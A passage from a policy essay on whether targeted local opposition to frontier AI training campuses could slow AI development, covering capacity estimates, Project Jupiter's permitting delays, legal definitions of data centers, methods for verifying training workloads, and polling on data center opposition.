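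As more states impose bans, developers have a harder time moving blocked projects to another state. *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, argues that a few state bans would not affect AI progress, because a data center in Texas works as well as one in New York. But it also reports that Texas paused data center construction in August 2026, without describing the terms. If the Texas pause is as broad as New York's, it matters more to a targeted campaign, because OpenAI's Abilene and Shackelford campuses are both in Texas.

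### The same gigawatt at one company

Blocking one campus may take capacity from a single developer, while a state ban takes it from the whole industry. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have five to six gigawatts at the end of 2026. One gigawatt would be 17 to 20 percent of either company's capacity, compared with 2 percent of a national total of 50 gigawatts.

This difference is the strongest argument for targeting AI training campuses. Fighting a campus for OpenAI takes about as many hearings and lawyers as fighting one shared by dozens of cloud customers, but blocking the OpenAI campus could deprive a frontier developer of roughly ten times as large a share of its capacity.

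Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of how much time the developer would lose. Suppose OpenAI has 5.5 gigawatts, uses half for research and half for inference, and then has to do without one gigawatt for six months. If its research staff stays the same, the delay depends on where the company makes the cut:

| Who bears the loss of one gigawatt | Cut in computing | Progress lost over six months |
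|---|---|---|
| An industry with 50 gigawatts, evenly | 2% | 2 days |
| OpenAI, evenly | 18% | 16 days |
| OpenAI, all from research | 36% of research | 34 days |
| OpenAI, all from inference | none in research | 0 days |
| OpenAI, evenly, after renting 80% of it elsewhere | 4% | 3 days |

The formula describes software progress from many experiments. It leaves out the case where the blocked campus was the only place to do a very large training run, and in that case the delay would be longer.

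Sixteen days is a much longer delay than a state ban achieves, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's other rivals would be unaffected. If the danger comes from the first company to train a certain kind of model, slowing one developer helps only if that developer would have been first or if opponents can slow its rivals too.

The effect of blocking one campus also shrinks as the company grows. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, the company will add a gigawatt about every eight weeks next year, and one blocked gigawatt will equal only 8 percent of its capacity by the end of that year. A campaign against a campus that opens in 2028 would need to block several gigawatts to have the effect that blocking one has now.

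As the last row of the table shows, renting is a serious problem for the argument because a developer that can rent working capacity doesn't have to wait for displacement. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their computing capacity from several companies. When Anthropic ran short this spring, it rented all of Colossus 1, which already had chips and power.

Renting doesn't create new chips, however, so other customers get fewer. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip has risen about 30 percent this year, and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. If opponents blocked one of their campuses, the two companies would probably outbid smaller customers for the remaining chips. The country would still be short a gigawatt until somebody built a replacement, but much of the shortage would fall on startups, universities and ordinary businesses, the customers that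 targeted opposition is supposed to spare.

The companies could probably afford to pay 30 percent more for compute, though the increase would be painful. A gigawatt of chips like those at Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, which would cost $21 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour. A 30 percent increase would add $6 billion. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

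Finding a gigawatt's worth of chips at once would be harder. The Colossus 1 lease gave Anthropic around 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what it would need to replace a gigawatt, and SpaceX had unusual technical reasons to give up the site. In a market this tight, a developer that unexpectedly lost a gigawatt would probably need months to replace it. The delay would do the most damage if the campus was nearly finished and the company had already planned its work around it.

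### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter in New Mexico comes closest to testing this. Oracle and OpenAI are developing the campus in Doña Ana County, near the Mexican border. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports plans for four buildings on 1,400 acres, 2.5 gigawatts of power and an investment of up to $165 billion. This is almost certainly the site that Epoch AI calls OpenAI Stargate New Mexico, since that site's projected 1,750 megawatts of IT power plus 40 percent overhead comes to 2.45 gigawatts.

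By early November 2026, the campus had buildings but no power for them, according to *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). The obstacle was the developers' plan to generate their own electricity from gas, which required a state air permit and a pipeline. The county government had supported the project. States Newsroom reports that county officials backed $165 billion in bonds for it in 2025.

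The pipeline has the clearest record of delay. Its route crosses state trust land, and the elected land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused it in March and again on July 15. She objected to the project's emissions and its burden on the state's water. In August the pipeline company pushed the opening date back five and a half months, from August 15, 2026, to February 1, 2027. The pipeline is small, at 17 miles long and about $60 million.

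The air permit's history is more complicated, and the developers caused some of the delay. They first applied to run gas turbines and diesel generators. In April 2026 they filed a new application for fuel cells, which Oracle (2026) presents as a way to reduce emissions and water use. Public comment on it opened around the start of June. Several state lawmakers had also asked for a public hearing. The Durango Herald reports that the state postponed its decision to July 21, partly because of the hearing. The state later moved the hearing to September, according to *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center's air quality permit application rescheduled* (Bowling, 2026).

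Then environmental groups went to court, arguing that the state had denied them due process. The state supreme court paused both the air permit and a permit for well water (Brown, 2026, *New Mexico pressed pause on a massive data center*). It stopped the air permit process on August 23 (Davis, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*), and on September 1 it refused the developers' request to resume part of it. But the judges unanimously lifted the pause on September 17, after 25 days, and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

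In October the problem was the emissions themselves. Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) reports that state officials' emails showed independent modeling had found more pollution than the developers predicted. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) adds that some of the estimated concentrations had doubled. Oracle responded by promising to cut the site's emissions by more than 30 percent. In November the developers joined the state in asking for a later hearing, the first time they had wanted to slow the process.

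These delays overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. If the state had granted the air permit in July, the campus would still have had no pipeline until February. According to Gentin (2026), in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*, the developers were still waiting for the air permit before starting construction in October, so a pipeline approved in March would have had no power plant to supply. The campus will probably be at least half a year late. Opponents and sympathetic officials caused a good part of that delay, but the developers' choice of power supply gave them the opportunity.

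Jupiter is a partial counterexample to Masley's remark that no block has hit a frontier training campus. It is one of the largest sites being built for a frontier developer, and opposition has helped delay it. Masley also suggests that training campuses often escape opposition because they are far from angry neighbors, with Colossus as the exception. Jupiter is in the Chihuahuan Desert and would generate its own electricity, but people still object to it. WNYC's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves* describes a man six miles away who keeps drilling his well deeper and fears that the campus will use up the water.

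Nobody has permanently refused the campus. It isn't a training campus yet, and OpenAI could use it mainly for inference. States Newsroom describes it as a data center "to train OpenAI and Oracle", but that loose wording gives little indication of what the chips will do.

The effect on OpenAI is uncertain too. If the four buildings are the same size, each would use about 625 megawatts, or 10 to 12 percent of the capacity that forecasters expect OpenAI to have at the end of the year. By the formula above, losing one building for six months would set OpenAI back about nine days if it cut all its work evenly and rented no replacement capacity. Oracle told federal regulators in May that "time is of the essence", but a company that wants a permit would say this whether or not a delay mattered much.

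Oracle may also lose less than it would seem from the idle buildings. It expected to finish the last building 18 months after the first, so much of the 2.5 gigawatts wasn't due until later. If construction continues during the dispute, Oracle could start using several buildings soon after the power arrives and make up some of the lost time.

### When a campus can still be stopped

Opponents usually have the most legal power at the start of a project, when a refusal costs the developer least. Local officials must vote on any rezoning a site needs, and they can refuse it or adopt a moratorium first. The AI Now Institute, a research group that publishes advice for data center opponents, recommends moratoriums of at least 180 days. It cites Groton, Connecticut, which paused data centers above 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500. That ban rules out a gigawatt campus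 in Groton, but a developer that hasn't bought land there can look elsewhere.

Tax breaks come up at about the same time. Refusing them makes the campus more expensive but doesn't forbid it, and a company that urgently needs the capacity may pay the full tax. Refusal matters most when another county offers the developer a better deal, which is also when the campus can most easily move elsewhere.

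Air and water permits can give opponents more influence once a developer has started building, because a delay leaves it with expensive buildings it can't use, as at Jupiter. But state agencies judge these permits on pollution and water, so a developer can often win approval by changing the design. At Jupiter the likely result is a campus with lower emissions, which would satisfy some opponents but wouldn't reduce the amount of training.

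Opponents can have an even better chance of stopping a campus at its power connection, because a single missing pipeline or transmission line may leave it without electricity. People outside the county, such as New Mexico's land commissioner, also have a say in that connection. Developers can avoid some of this risk by choosing a site with enough grid power, but few sites can get a gigawatt quickly. That scarcity is the main reason to think displacement is slower for giant campuses than for ordinary data centers, which can use smaller connections in many more places.

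Expansions of existing campuses give opponents another chance, and a larger one than the attention to new sites suggests. Epoch AI projects that Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle, Prometheus and Colossus 2 will together add 3.4 gigawatts of IT power by 2028, more than half of what either OpenAI or Anthropic is likely to have at the end of this year. Opponents could affect that growth wherever the owners still need land, permits or power, but the chance has mostly passed where officials approved the whole campus at the start.

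Once a site is running, opponents can do much less. Neighbors can still challenge an operating permit or complain about noise, but the owner can often fix the problem with different generators or quieter fans without shutting down the computers. State laws can apply to existing sites, but they usually make them cleaner or more expensive to run. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) describes a shelved bill that would require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. A campus could comply by buying more renewable electricity and continue training models.

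## Rules that could separate training campuses from other data centers

New Mexico's officials judged Project Jupiter on its emissions and water, so they didn't need to know what OpenAI would do with the computers. Officials enforcing a rule against frontier training would need to know that, and they would need a test they could apply both before construction and years later, when the tenant may have changed.

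### How existing texts define a data center

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate, would stop the construction and upgrading of every "artificial intelligence data center". A site of any size qualifies if companies use it for the "development or operation" of AI models "at scale". Development includes training and operation includes inference, so the bill treats training and inference sites alike.

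A site also qualifies if its capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either liquid cooling or the equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. This is the part an inspector could apply, because the bill never defines "at scale". Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June 2026 with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

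New York's Executive Order 62 doesn't mention AI in its definition of a data center. According to *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, the order covers sites that provide storage, cloud computing or content delivery around the clock and can consume 50 megawatts or more. Facilities that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

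The order pauses only the state environmental department's discretionary permits, which require officials to use their judgment. Towns can still issue their own permits. A large project that needs only local approval may therefore escape the pause, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The pause lasts until the state completes an environmental study. The order sets no deadline for the study, though some accounts describe the pause as lasting up to a year.

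The research exemption would be awkward in a rule about training because a frontier developer could argue that a campus used for experiments and training runs is mainly a research facility. The exemption's examples include quantum computing and biomedical research. New York's officials would probably reject the developer's argument, but anyone who copied the exemption into a targeted rule would be wise to add that developing commercial AI models doesn't count as research.

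Maine's bill, LD 307, had the simplest definition. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* defines a data center as any facility that mainly contains electronic equipment for handling digital information and controls the environment to keep that equipment working. The bill would have barred towns and state agencies from approving any data center with a load of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027. It had no exemptions, even for hospitals.

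In her veto letter, published by the Maine Governor's Office (2026), Governor Janet Mills called a moratorium appropriate and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the $550 million mill project. Five days after the veto, the House voted 72–65 for the bill, 20 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override her (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*). The County's *Maine’s proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring* reports that the bill could also have restricted a 26-megawatt project in a warehouse on a former air force base.

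Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), comes closest to singling out frontier training. President Biden signed it to speed up construction, and it defined a "frontier AI data center" as one capable of developing, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. President Trump revoked it six months later. His replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), favors projects with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data.

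Biden's definition depends on what a site could do, so officials wouldn't have to monitor the chips. But a 50-megawatt site could train most of this year's Claude models in less than two months each, so the definition would now cover many medium-sized AI data centers.

Three hypothetical sites show how the texts differ. The first is a one-gigawatt campus rented entirely by a frontier AI developer. The second is a 150-megawatt cloud site that serves banks, shops and government agencies and has one hall of liquid-cooled AI servers. The third is a 30-megawatt facility with a few racks of AI chips, which a hospital and a university share for patient records, teaching and medical research.

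| Text | 1 GW frontier campus | 150 MW cloud site | 30 MW hospital and university facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New York's Executive Order 62 | Covered if it needs a discretionary state permit | Covered if it needs a discretionary state permit | Not covered |
| Maine's LD 307 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Biden's order (revoked) | Covered | Not covered unless AI is its main use | Not covered |
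| Trump's order | Covered | Not covered unless AI adds over 100 MW of load | Not covered |

The Senate bill covers the hospital because of its AI racks. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, two ordinary eight-chip servers in one rack exceed the 20-kilowatt limit. Of the five texts, only the two federal orders separate the frontier campus from the cloud site, and both presidents meant their orders to help such campuses get built.

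### Five possible tests

**Size** is the easiest to check, because a utility has to know a site's peak load before connecting it. A limit of 500 megawatts would cover the five largest AI campuses and exempt the hypothetical cloud site. It would also cover a 600-megawatt campus with no frontier developer in it and would miss Google's sites around Columbus.

Which campuses a size limit covers depends heavily on how the rule counts buildings. New York's order combines buildings on the same or neighboring land. The Senate bill adds "otherwise connected sites" under common control. If a court accepted optical fiber as a connection, Google's three Columbus sites would count as one 773-megawatt site. Maine's bill refers to a single facility, so a developer could have argued that a gigawatt campus of 53 buildings, each using 19 megawatts, contained no data center above the limit. Davis Polk already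 suggests that clients consider redesigning projects to stay below New York's 50-megawatt threshold.

A bill introduced in the Kentucky Legislature (2026) combines two thresholds, a peak of at least 15 megawatts and a monthly load factor of at least 60 percent. The load factor is average demand divided by peak demand, so a site that peaks at 100 megawatts and averages 70 has a load factor of 70 percent. A utility can calculate it from its ordinary records. The load factor may help separate data centers from factories that close at night, but it doesn't separate training from inference, since a company can keep its chips busy with either.

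**Hardware** is also fairly easy to check, since a building inspector can see the racks and cooling in the plans. The Senate bill's test should pick out most AI buildings, but it can't separate training from inference because the same chips do both. A network test might work better, because a large training run needs fast connections among thousands of chips. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, rescinded in January 2025, required companies to report clusters in a single data center with links above 100 gigabits a second and a capacity of 10^20 operations a second. That capacity takes roughly 100,000 H100s, or 85 megawatts of chips like those at Colossus 2.

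This test would cover the gigawatt campus and exempt the cloud site and the hospital. It would also cover big inference clusters with fast networks, and it would miss smaller sites that share one training run. As chips get more efficient, buildings that use less and less power would meet the test.

A rule based on **use** would suit targeted opposition best, but use is hard to define. A plain ban on AI training would stop the university from training a model to read X-rays. Limiting the ban to frontier models would fix that, but the official would still have to decide whether a chip generating practice answers for reinforcement learning counts as training or inference. Dean and Larsen, whose plan would give auditors a company's own records, say it is hard to define precisely which work makes models more capable.

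A rule based on the **tenant** would be easier to apply, because an official can read a lease without knowing anything about the workload. Lawmakers would need to define a frontier developer. California's AI safety law already identifies companies by their training compute and revenue, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report from the AI policy research center GovAI.

Such a rule has the same weaknesses as a campaign that picks sites by their user. It covers inference for customers as well as research, and it fits Google badly. It could also miss capacity that a developer rents through a cloud company, unless the landlord had to name the final user and report any change.

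**Training compute** has been used in laws that regulate models. GovAI lists the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models with "systemic risk" and the 10^26 FLOP threshold above which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report. A building rule could forbid using a site for any part of a run above such a threshold. This would spare nearly every hospital, university and cloud customer. At 10^26 FLOP, however, it would also spare most of this year's Claude models, and developers are getting more out of models by spending computing on inference, which doesn't count toward the threshold. An outsider can use a site's power to estimate the largest run it could do, but only the developer knows the size of a run that several sites share.

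The most workable rule would probably combine size and tenant, for example by covering sites above 300 megawatts where frontier developers use more than half the capacity. That would include all five of the largest campuses and exempt the imagined cloud site and hospital. Officials could use utility records and leases to check whether a site qualifies. The rule would miss a developer that rents many smaller sites. Supporters also couldn't accurately call it a ban on training, because it would cover a campus used only to answer customers' questions.

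### Checking what the computers do

A rule based on use needs somebody who can tell training from inference without taking the company's word for it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the split between them among the things that inspectors could verify "today or in the near future". In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a LessWrong writer who says he isn't an expert, concludes that the technical tools still aren't ready. Recent experiments are promising, but for large campuses they support his conclusion.

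For a local government, the most useful way to detect training would be a power meter outside the building. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, which uses less power, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. The frequency changes as chips overheat or network links get congested, so a test for one fixed frequency fails. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used an algorithm that follows the changing frequency over five minutes.

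In simulations, the algorithm detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. It needed at least two readings a second, while the usual utility meter records one every 15 minutes or so. It also detected every run when the main run's share of the AI load fell as low as 20 percent, which is encouraging for campuses with mixed workloads.

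Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising a training run. The most effective one hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments on a real chip, training with that disguise took 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. Few developers would use that much extra computing just to appear to comply with a county's rules.

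However, the researchers had no measurements from a real data center. Other machines with a regular cycle can also trigger a false detection, and power equipment that happened to filter out the rhythm roughly halved the detection rate in some tests. The method looks for one dominant run, so the simulated sites without a major run still had several small training jobs in the background. It might therefore miss a campus where a developer tested a thousand ideas with small runs, although such experiments use much more of a developer's computing than final training runs do.

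Measuring individual chips gives a clearer signal. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. It recognized training mainly by the step in which the chip adjusts the model's parameters, which inference doesn't include.

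The researchers tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The detector detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of them, even when the disguise was new to it. It detected 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, and at least 98 percent after the researchers added a rule for that case.

An inspector could probe a random sample of a campus's chips instead of every one. If a tenth of the chips were training, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99.5 percent of the time. But the inspector would need to enter the building and return often, because the company could change the work after a visit. Nobody has shown that results from one chip design carry over to others, such as the Amazon chips at New Carlisle.

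A chip's built-in readings can also help show whether it is being used for training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chips. They identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy overall, but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguised cases.

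The software also mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. At an inference site with 100,000 chips, that error rate would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips. A campus owner might also be able to falsify the readings, so a regulator would need tamper-proof hardware. The method is more practical for a cloud company checking on a customer, because the customer controls only its own software. Oracle could check OpenAI this way, for example, although a cloud company has little reason to report a major customer.

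Cloud companies already keep other useful records for billing and maintenance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists records of the type and number of chips a customer uses, the hours of use, the network layout, the power draw and the network traffic. On one dataset, software that used power, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of models. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads a training run over several providers, because each provider sees only its own part.

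Dean and Larsen's proposal would avoid most of the guesswork by using the developer's records. Each developer would log every job on its chips, including the user, chip type, time, model and data. AI software and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't. The developer would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the group that doesn't make models more capable. An independent auditor would check the results.

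Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to mislead the auditor. They estimate that capping capabilities work at 15 percent of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They published the plan quickly and aren't very confident in its details.

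With an error of 6 percent, it is possible to tell whether a company has really moved most of its computing away from research, but not to rule out a particular training run. If the figure means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a developer with 5.5 gigawatts could misreport 330 megawatts, enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine days.

The proposed logs also cover a whole company without recording where the work was done. Adding the location would be simple, but a log for one campus would leave out the company's work elsewhere. A county with a complete log for New Carlisle, for example, would not learn what Anthropic was doing in Memphis. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips needs audited disclosures, because a company could otherwise do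 the restricted work on computers that nobody monitors.

### Conditions instead of bans

A local government that can't reliably enforce a ban on training could still attach conditions to a campus's approval. The simplest condition would require the owner to name every company that uses more than, say, 50 megawatts, describe the main purpose of that use, and report changes within 30 days. Under such a rule, Memphis residents would have learned from an official notice that Anthropic was taking over Colossus 1. The county could check the names against leases, though it might have to take the stated purpose largely on trust.

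Current proposals would require little of this. The quarterly reports in the U.S. Senate bill would cover eleven subjects for each site, including water, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not the tenant's name or what the computers are used for. The Energy Department might still learn both through the subpoenas and inspections it could use to enforce the moratorium. Maine's bill would have had a council study data sharing and nondisclosure agreements, but mainly to help officials plan for electricity and water.

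A second condition could require notice before a large training run. The rule should count computation at all sites used for the run. Otherwise, a developer could split a run of 10^27 FLOP equally among twelve campuses and keep each one below a threshold of 10^26, at about 8 × 10^25. It would make more sense to send the notice to a state agency with technical staff than to a county clerk, who can't do much with it.

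Residents could also ask for safety terms in a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises jobs, money or other benefits in return for local support. The developer might promise to pay for an independent auditor or to publish safety test results for models trained on the site. The template agreement from the NAACP, a civil rights organization, defines the community as residents, workers and organizations in the affected area. Under such a contract, people elsewhere who fear advanced AI would have to rely on the neighbors to enforce the safety terms, and the neighbors might focus on noise or jobs instead.

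Developers have a good reason to accept conditions like these if refusing would mean a delay. At $2 per chip-hour, a gigawatt of chips like those at Colossus 2 is worth about $58 million a day, so even an expensive audit would cost less than a short delay. A promise not to train at all would be much harder to get, because the company would lose the freedom to move work between sites, which is part of what makes a campus valuable.

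Counties may not have the power to demand all of this, because they have only the authority their state gives them. Zoning is supposed to regulate how land is used, so courts are often suspicious of rules about who uses it, such as a rule based on the tenant. A county that banned training but allowed inference would have to explain why they are different uses of land when neighbors would hear the same noise from both.

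The US Supreme Court also requires that any land or money a government demands in exchange for a permit be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A fee for damaged roads can meet that standard, but a county would struggle to calculate a fee for the risk of losing control of AI. A request for a tenant's name should be easier to defend because it doesn't demand property, though the developer may claim that the name is a trade secret.

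States have more freedom to regulate than local governments, and a disclosure law that applies directly to AI developers, as California's does, doesn't depend on zoning. Congress could override such state laws, and a governor acting alone has weaker legal authority than a legislature. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists several open questions about New York's order, including whether the governor had the authority to suspend permits and whether developers that had invested heavily have a right to continue under the old rules. The second question is a reason to set conditions before construction begins.

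A county has the most freedom to set conditions when the developer wants something the county isn't required to give. When Doña Ana County backed the bonds for Project Jupiter, it could have asked for the names of the users and notice of large training runs in return. If the developer broke the agreement, the county could go to court or withdraw a tax break. But another county might offer the same tax break without asking about AI.

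## Whether local opponents would accept the distinction

A county board will rarely ask a developer about AI training unless its voters care about the answer. The fifth premise of the argument for targeting is that the people behind most local opposition would go along with it. They could adopt the distinction and leave inference sites alone. Or they could keep their reasons for opposing data centers and work with AI-safety groups against a particular campus, which would require much less of them.

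### Three sites and their neighbors

How much a data center bothers its neighbors depends on its size, its design and how close they live. Suppose a frontier developer plans a one-gigawatt training campus in open country, two miles from the nearest houses, and another company plans a 100-megawatt inference site at the edge of a suburb, with houses 200 meters from the cooling fans.

The campus has ten times as many fans as the suburban data center, which makes it about 10 decibels louder at the same distance. But sound drops by roughly 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, and the campus's neighbors live two miles away rather than 200 meters. That is four doublings, which reduces the noise by about 24 decibels. The fans are therefore about 14 decibels louder for people in the suburb than for the campus's neighbors, a difference most people would call more than twice as loud.

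Water use depends mainly on the cooling system. If the inference site removed all its heat by evaporating water, it would use about 940,000 gallons a day at full power. The training campus could use almost no water with dry coolers, though it would then need more electricity.

A campus can raise electricity bills for people far from the site. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on power lines and generation for the campus and recovers a quarter of that from a million households. Each household pays $500, or $25 a year for 20 years before interest. On the same assumptions, the inference site would cost each household $2.50 a year. The developer could avoid much of the charge to households by building its own gas plant, but people downwind would then have a reason to object.

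The angriest neighbors live near the suburban inference site, which a targeted campaign would not oppose. AI-safety groups would therefore find allies against the remote training campus mostly among electricity customers and environmental groups across the state.

The third site is another gigawatt training campus, in a poor county of 25,000 people that raises $15 million a year from its other taxes. The county values the campus at $20 billion, taxes property at 1 percent and forgives 90 percent of the developer's bill. The campus still pays $20 million a year, or 57 percent of the county's tax revenue. A share that large is plausible, since data centers provide about 38 percent of general-fund revenue even in wealthy Loudoun County, Virginia.

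Opponents of this campus would be asking the county to give up $800 per resident every year, mostly for the benefit of people elsewhere. Many residents would side with the company. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Jay, Maine, the mill town whose project led to the governor's veto. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) note in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* that the town had struggled to find a new use for the mill after it closed in 2023 and had already approved the data center.

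Pike County, Ohio, may become a larger example. OpenAI is contracting for a campus there to meet its needs for "frontier training and growing demand for our products", so AI-safety campaigners would have good reason to target it. Further development will require new gas plants and transmission lines, which gives environmental groups a reason to object too. But in its announcement, OpenAI also promises more than $160 million in benefits. If all of it went to the county's roughly 27,000 residents, each would get about $5,900, although some of it is software credits for students elsewhere in Ohio.

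### How many people object

Public opinion has turned against data centers quickly. In March 2025, 51 percent of registered voters supported building them in their area and 26 percent opposed it, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, cites another 2025 survey, by the cooling company Airedale by Modine, in which 45 percent expected data centers to be good for their community and 19 percent expected them to be bad.

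Of the polls described here, every large national one since March 2026 found a majority opposed to local construction, though the pollsters worded their questions differently. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup asked about building a data center nearby "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." The University of Virginia used similar words in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026).

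The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports on a University of Pennsylvania survey that asked people about "new data centers" in their area. A quarter of respondents said they neither supported nor opposed them, which helps explain why the survey's figure for opposition is the lowest.

Heatmap Pro has asked an identically worded question four times, so its polls show the trend most clearly. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that opposition was about 42 percent in August 2025, 51 percent in February 2026 and 75 percent in August 2026.

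| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Oppose local construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Jones | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | 71% |
| Change Research | April 3–7 | 2,702 registered voters | 65% |
| National Security Institute | published June 17 | more than 3,200 adults | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% |
| Heatmap Pro, reported by NationofChange | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | about 75% |

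Most of these opponents aren't local campaigners. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Milltown Partners in which only 8 percent of opponents lived near a data center. National polls are therefore a good guide to how a statewide ballot measure might do, but not to what the 350 people at a town meeting want.

### What people say when asked why

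Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026) surveyed 8,512 adults from January 20 to 26. It described data centers as buildings full of computers that power streaming, AI, online banking and other things, then asked people who had heard of them whether they were mostly good or bad in five areas. About half said they were bad for the environment (53 percent) and for home energy costs (50 percent), and 40 percent said they were bad for the quality of life nearby. More people said they were good than bad for local jobs and tax revenue.

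Pew Research Center found that people who had heard a lot about data centers were more negative about all five effects it asked about, even tax revenue. None of the five concerned AI itself, so respondents who feared superintelligence had no way to say so.

Gallup let people answer in their own words in a separate web survey in April. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. According to The Washington Times (2026), 22 percent cited quality of life, 20 percent living costs, 16 percent pollution and 14 percent negative views of AI. One commentator counted every answer that might be connected with AI and got at most 41 percent. Even the 14 percent probably includes people who just dislike chatbots or worry about their jobs.

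Masley bases his point that very few opponents give reasons resembling AI safety on an open-ended question in Heatmap's poll. He adds that the opponents could still become allies.

Open-ended answers show what comes to mind first, which may be whatever people last saw in the news. When the Virginia researchers asked an open-ended question, opponents most often mentioned water, resources and the environment. But when the researchers listed five possible influences, including AI development, close to 80 percent of opponents said they had considered all five. Many people therefore have some concern about AI that they don't mention unless asked, but they can agree that it played a part without feeling strongly about it.

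### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Some commentators think opponents' complaints about water and electricity are mostly excuses, and that their true objection is to AI, big technology companies, big money and new construction in general. They argue that information about a data center's actual harms and benefits wins over only a few percent of people, because many don't believe it and the rest had other objections. They also point out that data centers now have less support than coal plants, whose pollution kills people nearby.

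A randomized University of Virginia experiment compared views of data centers with views of warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. People judged the other three on their pros and cons but used data centers to pass judgment on the whole AI industry, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First similarly says the opposition in his own survey reflects "growing concern about AI in general", according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026).

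An earlier survey, which YouGov conducted with 1,000 people in November 2025, suggests otherwise. The political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed it, says in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that Americans judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects. Concerns about quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in explaining support, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). But only 32 percent opposed a local data center then, so both findings could be right if people began to see data centers as a symbol of AI in 2026.

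The Annenberg results make it hard to believe that growing fear of AI caused the rise in opposition to local data centers. Opposition rose by 12 points between the spring and summer surveys, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change too small to be significant. People who used AI heavily were much less worried about it than people who never used it (29 percent against 54), yet they opposed local data centers almost as often (60 percent against 64). But the surveys can't rule out that people who already disliked AI only recently connected it with data centers.

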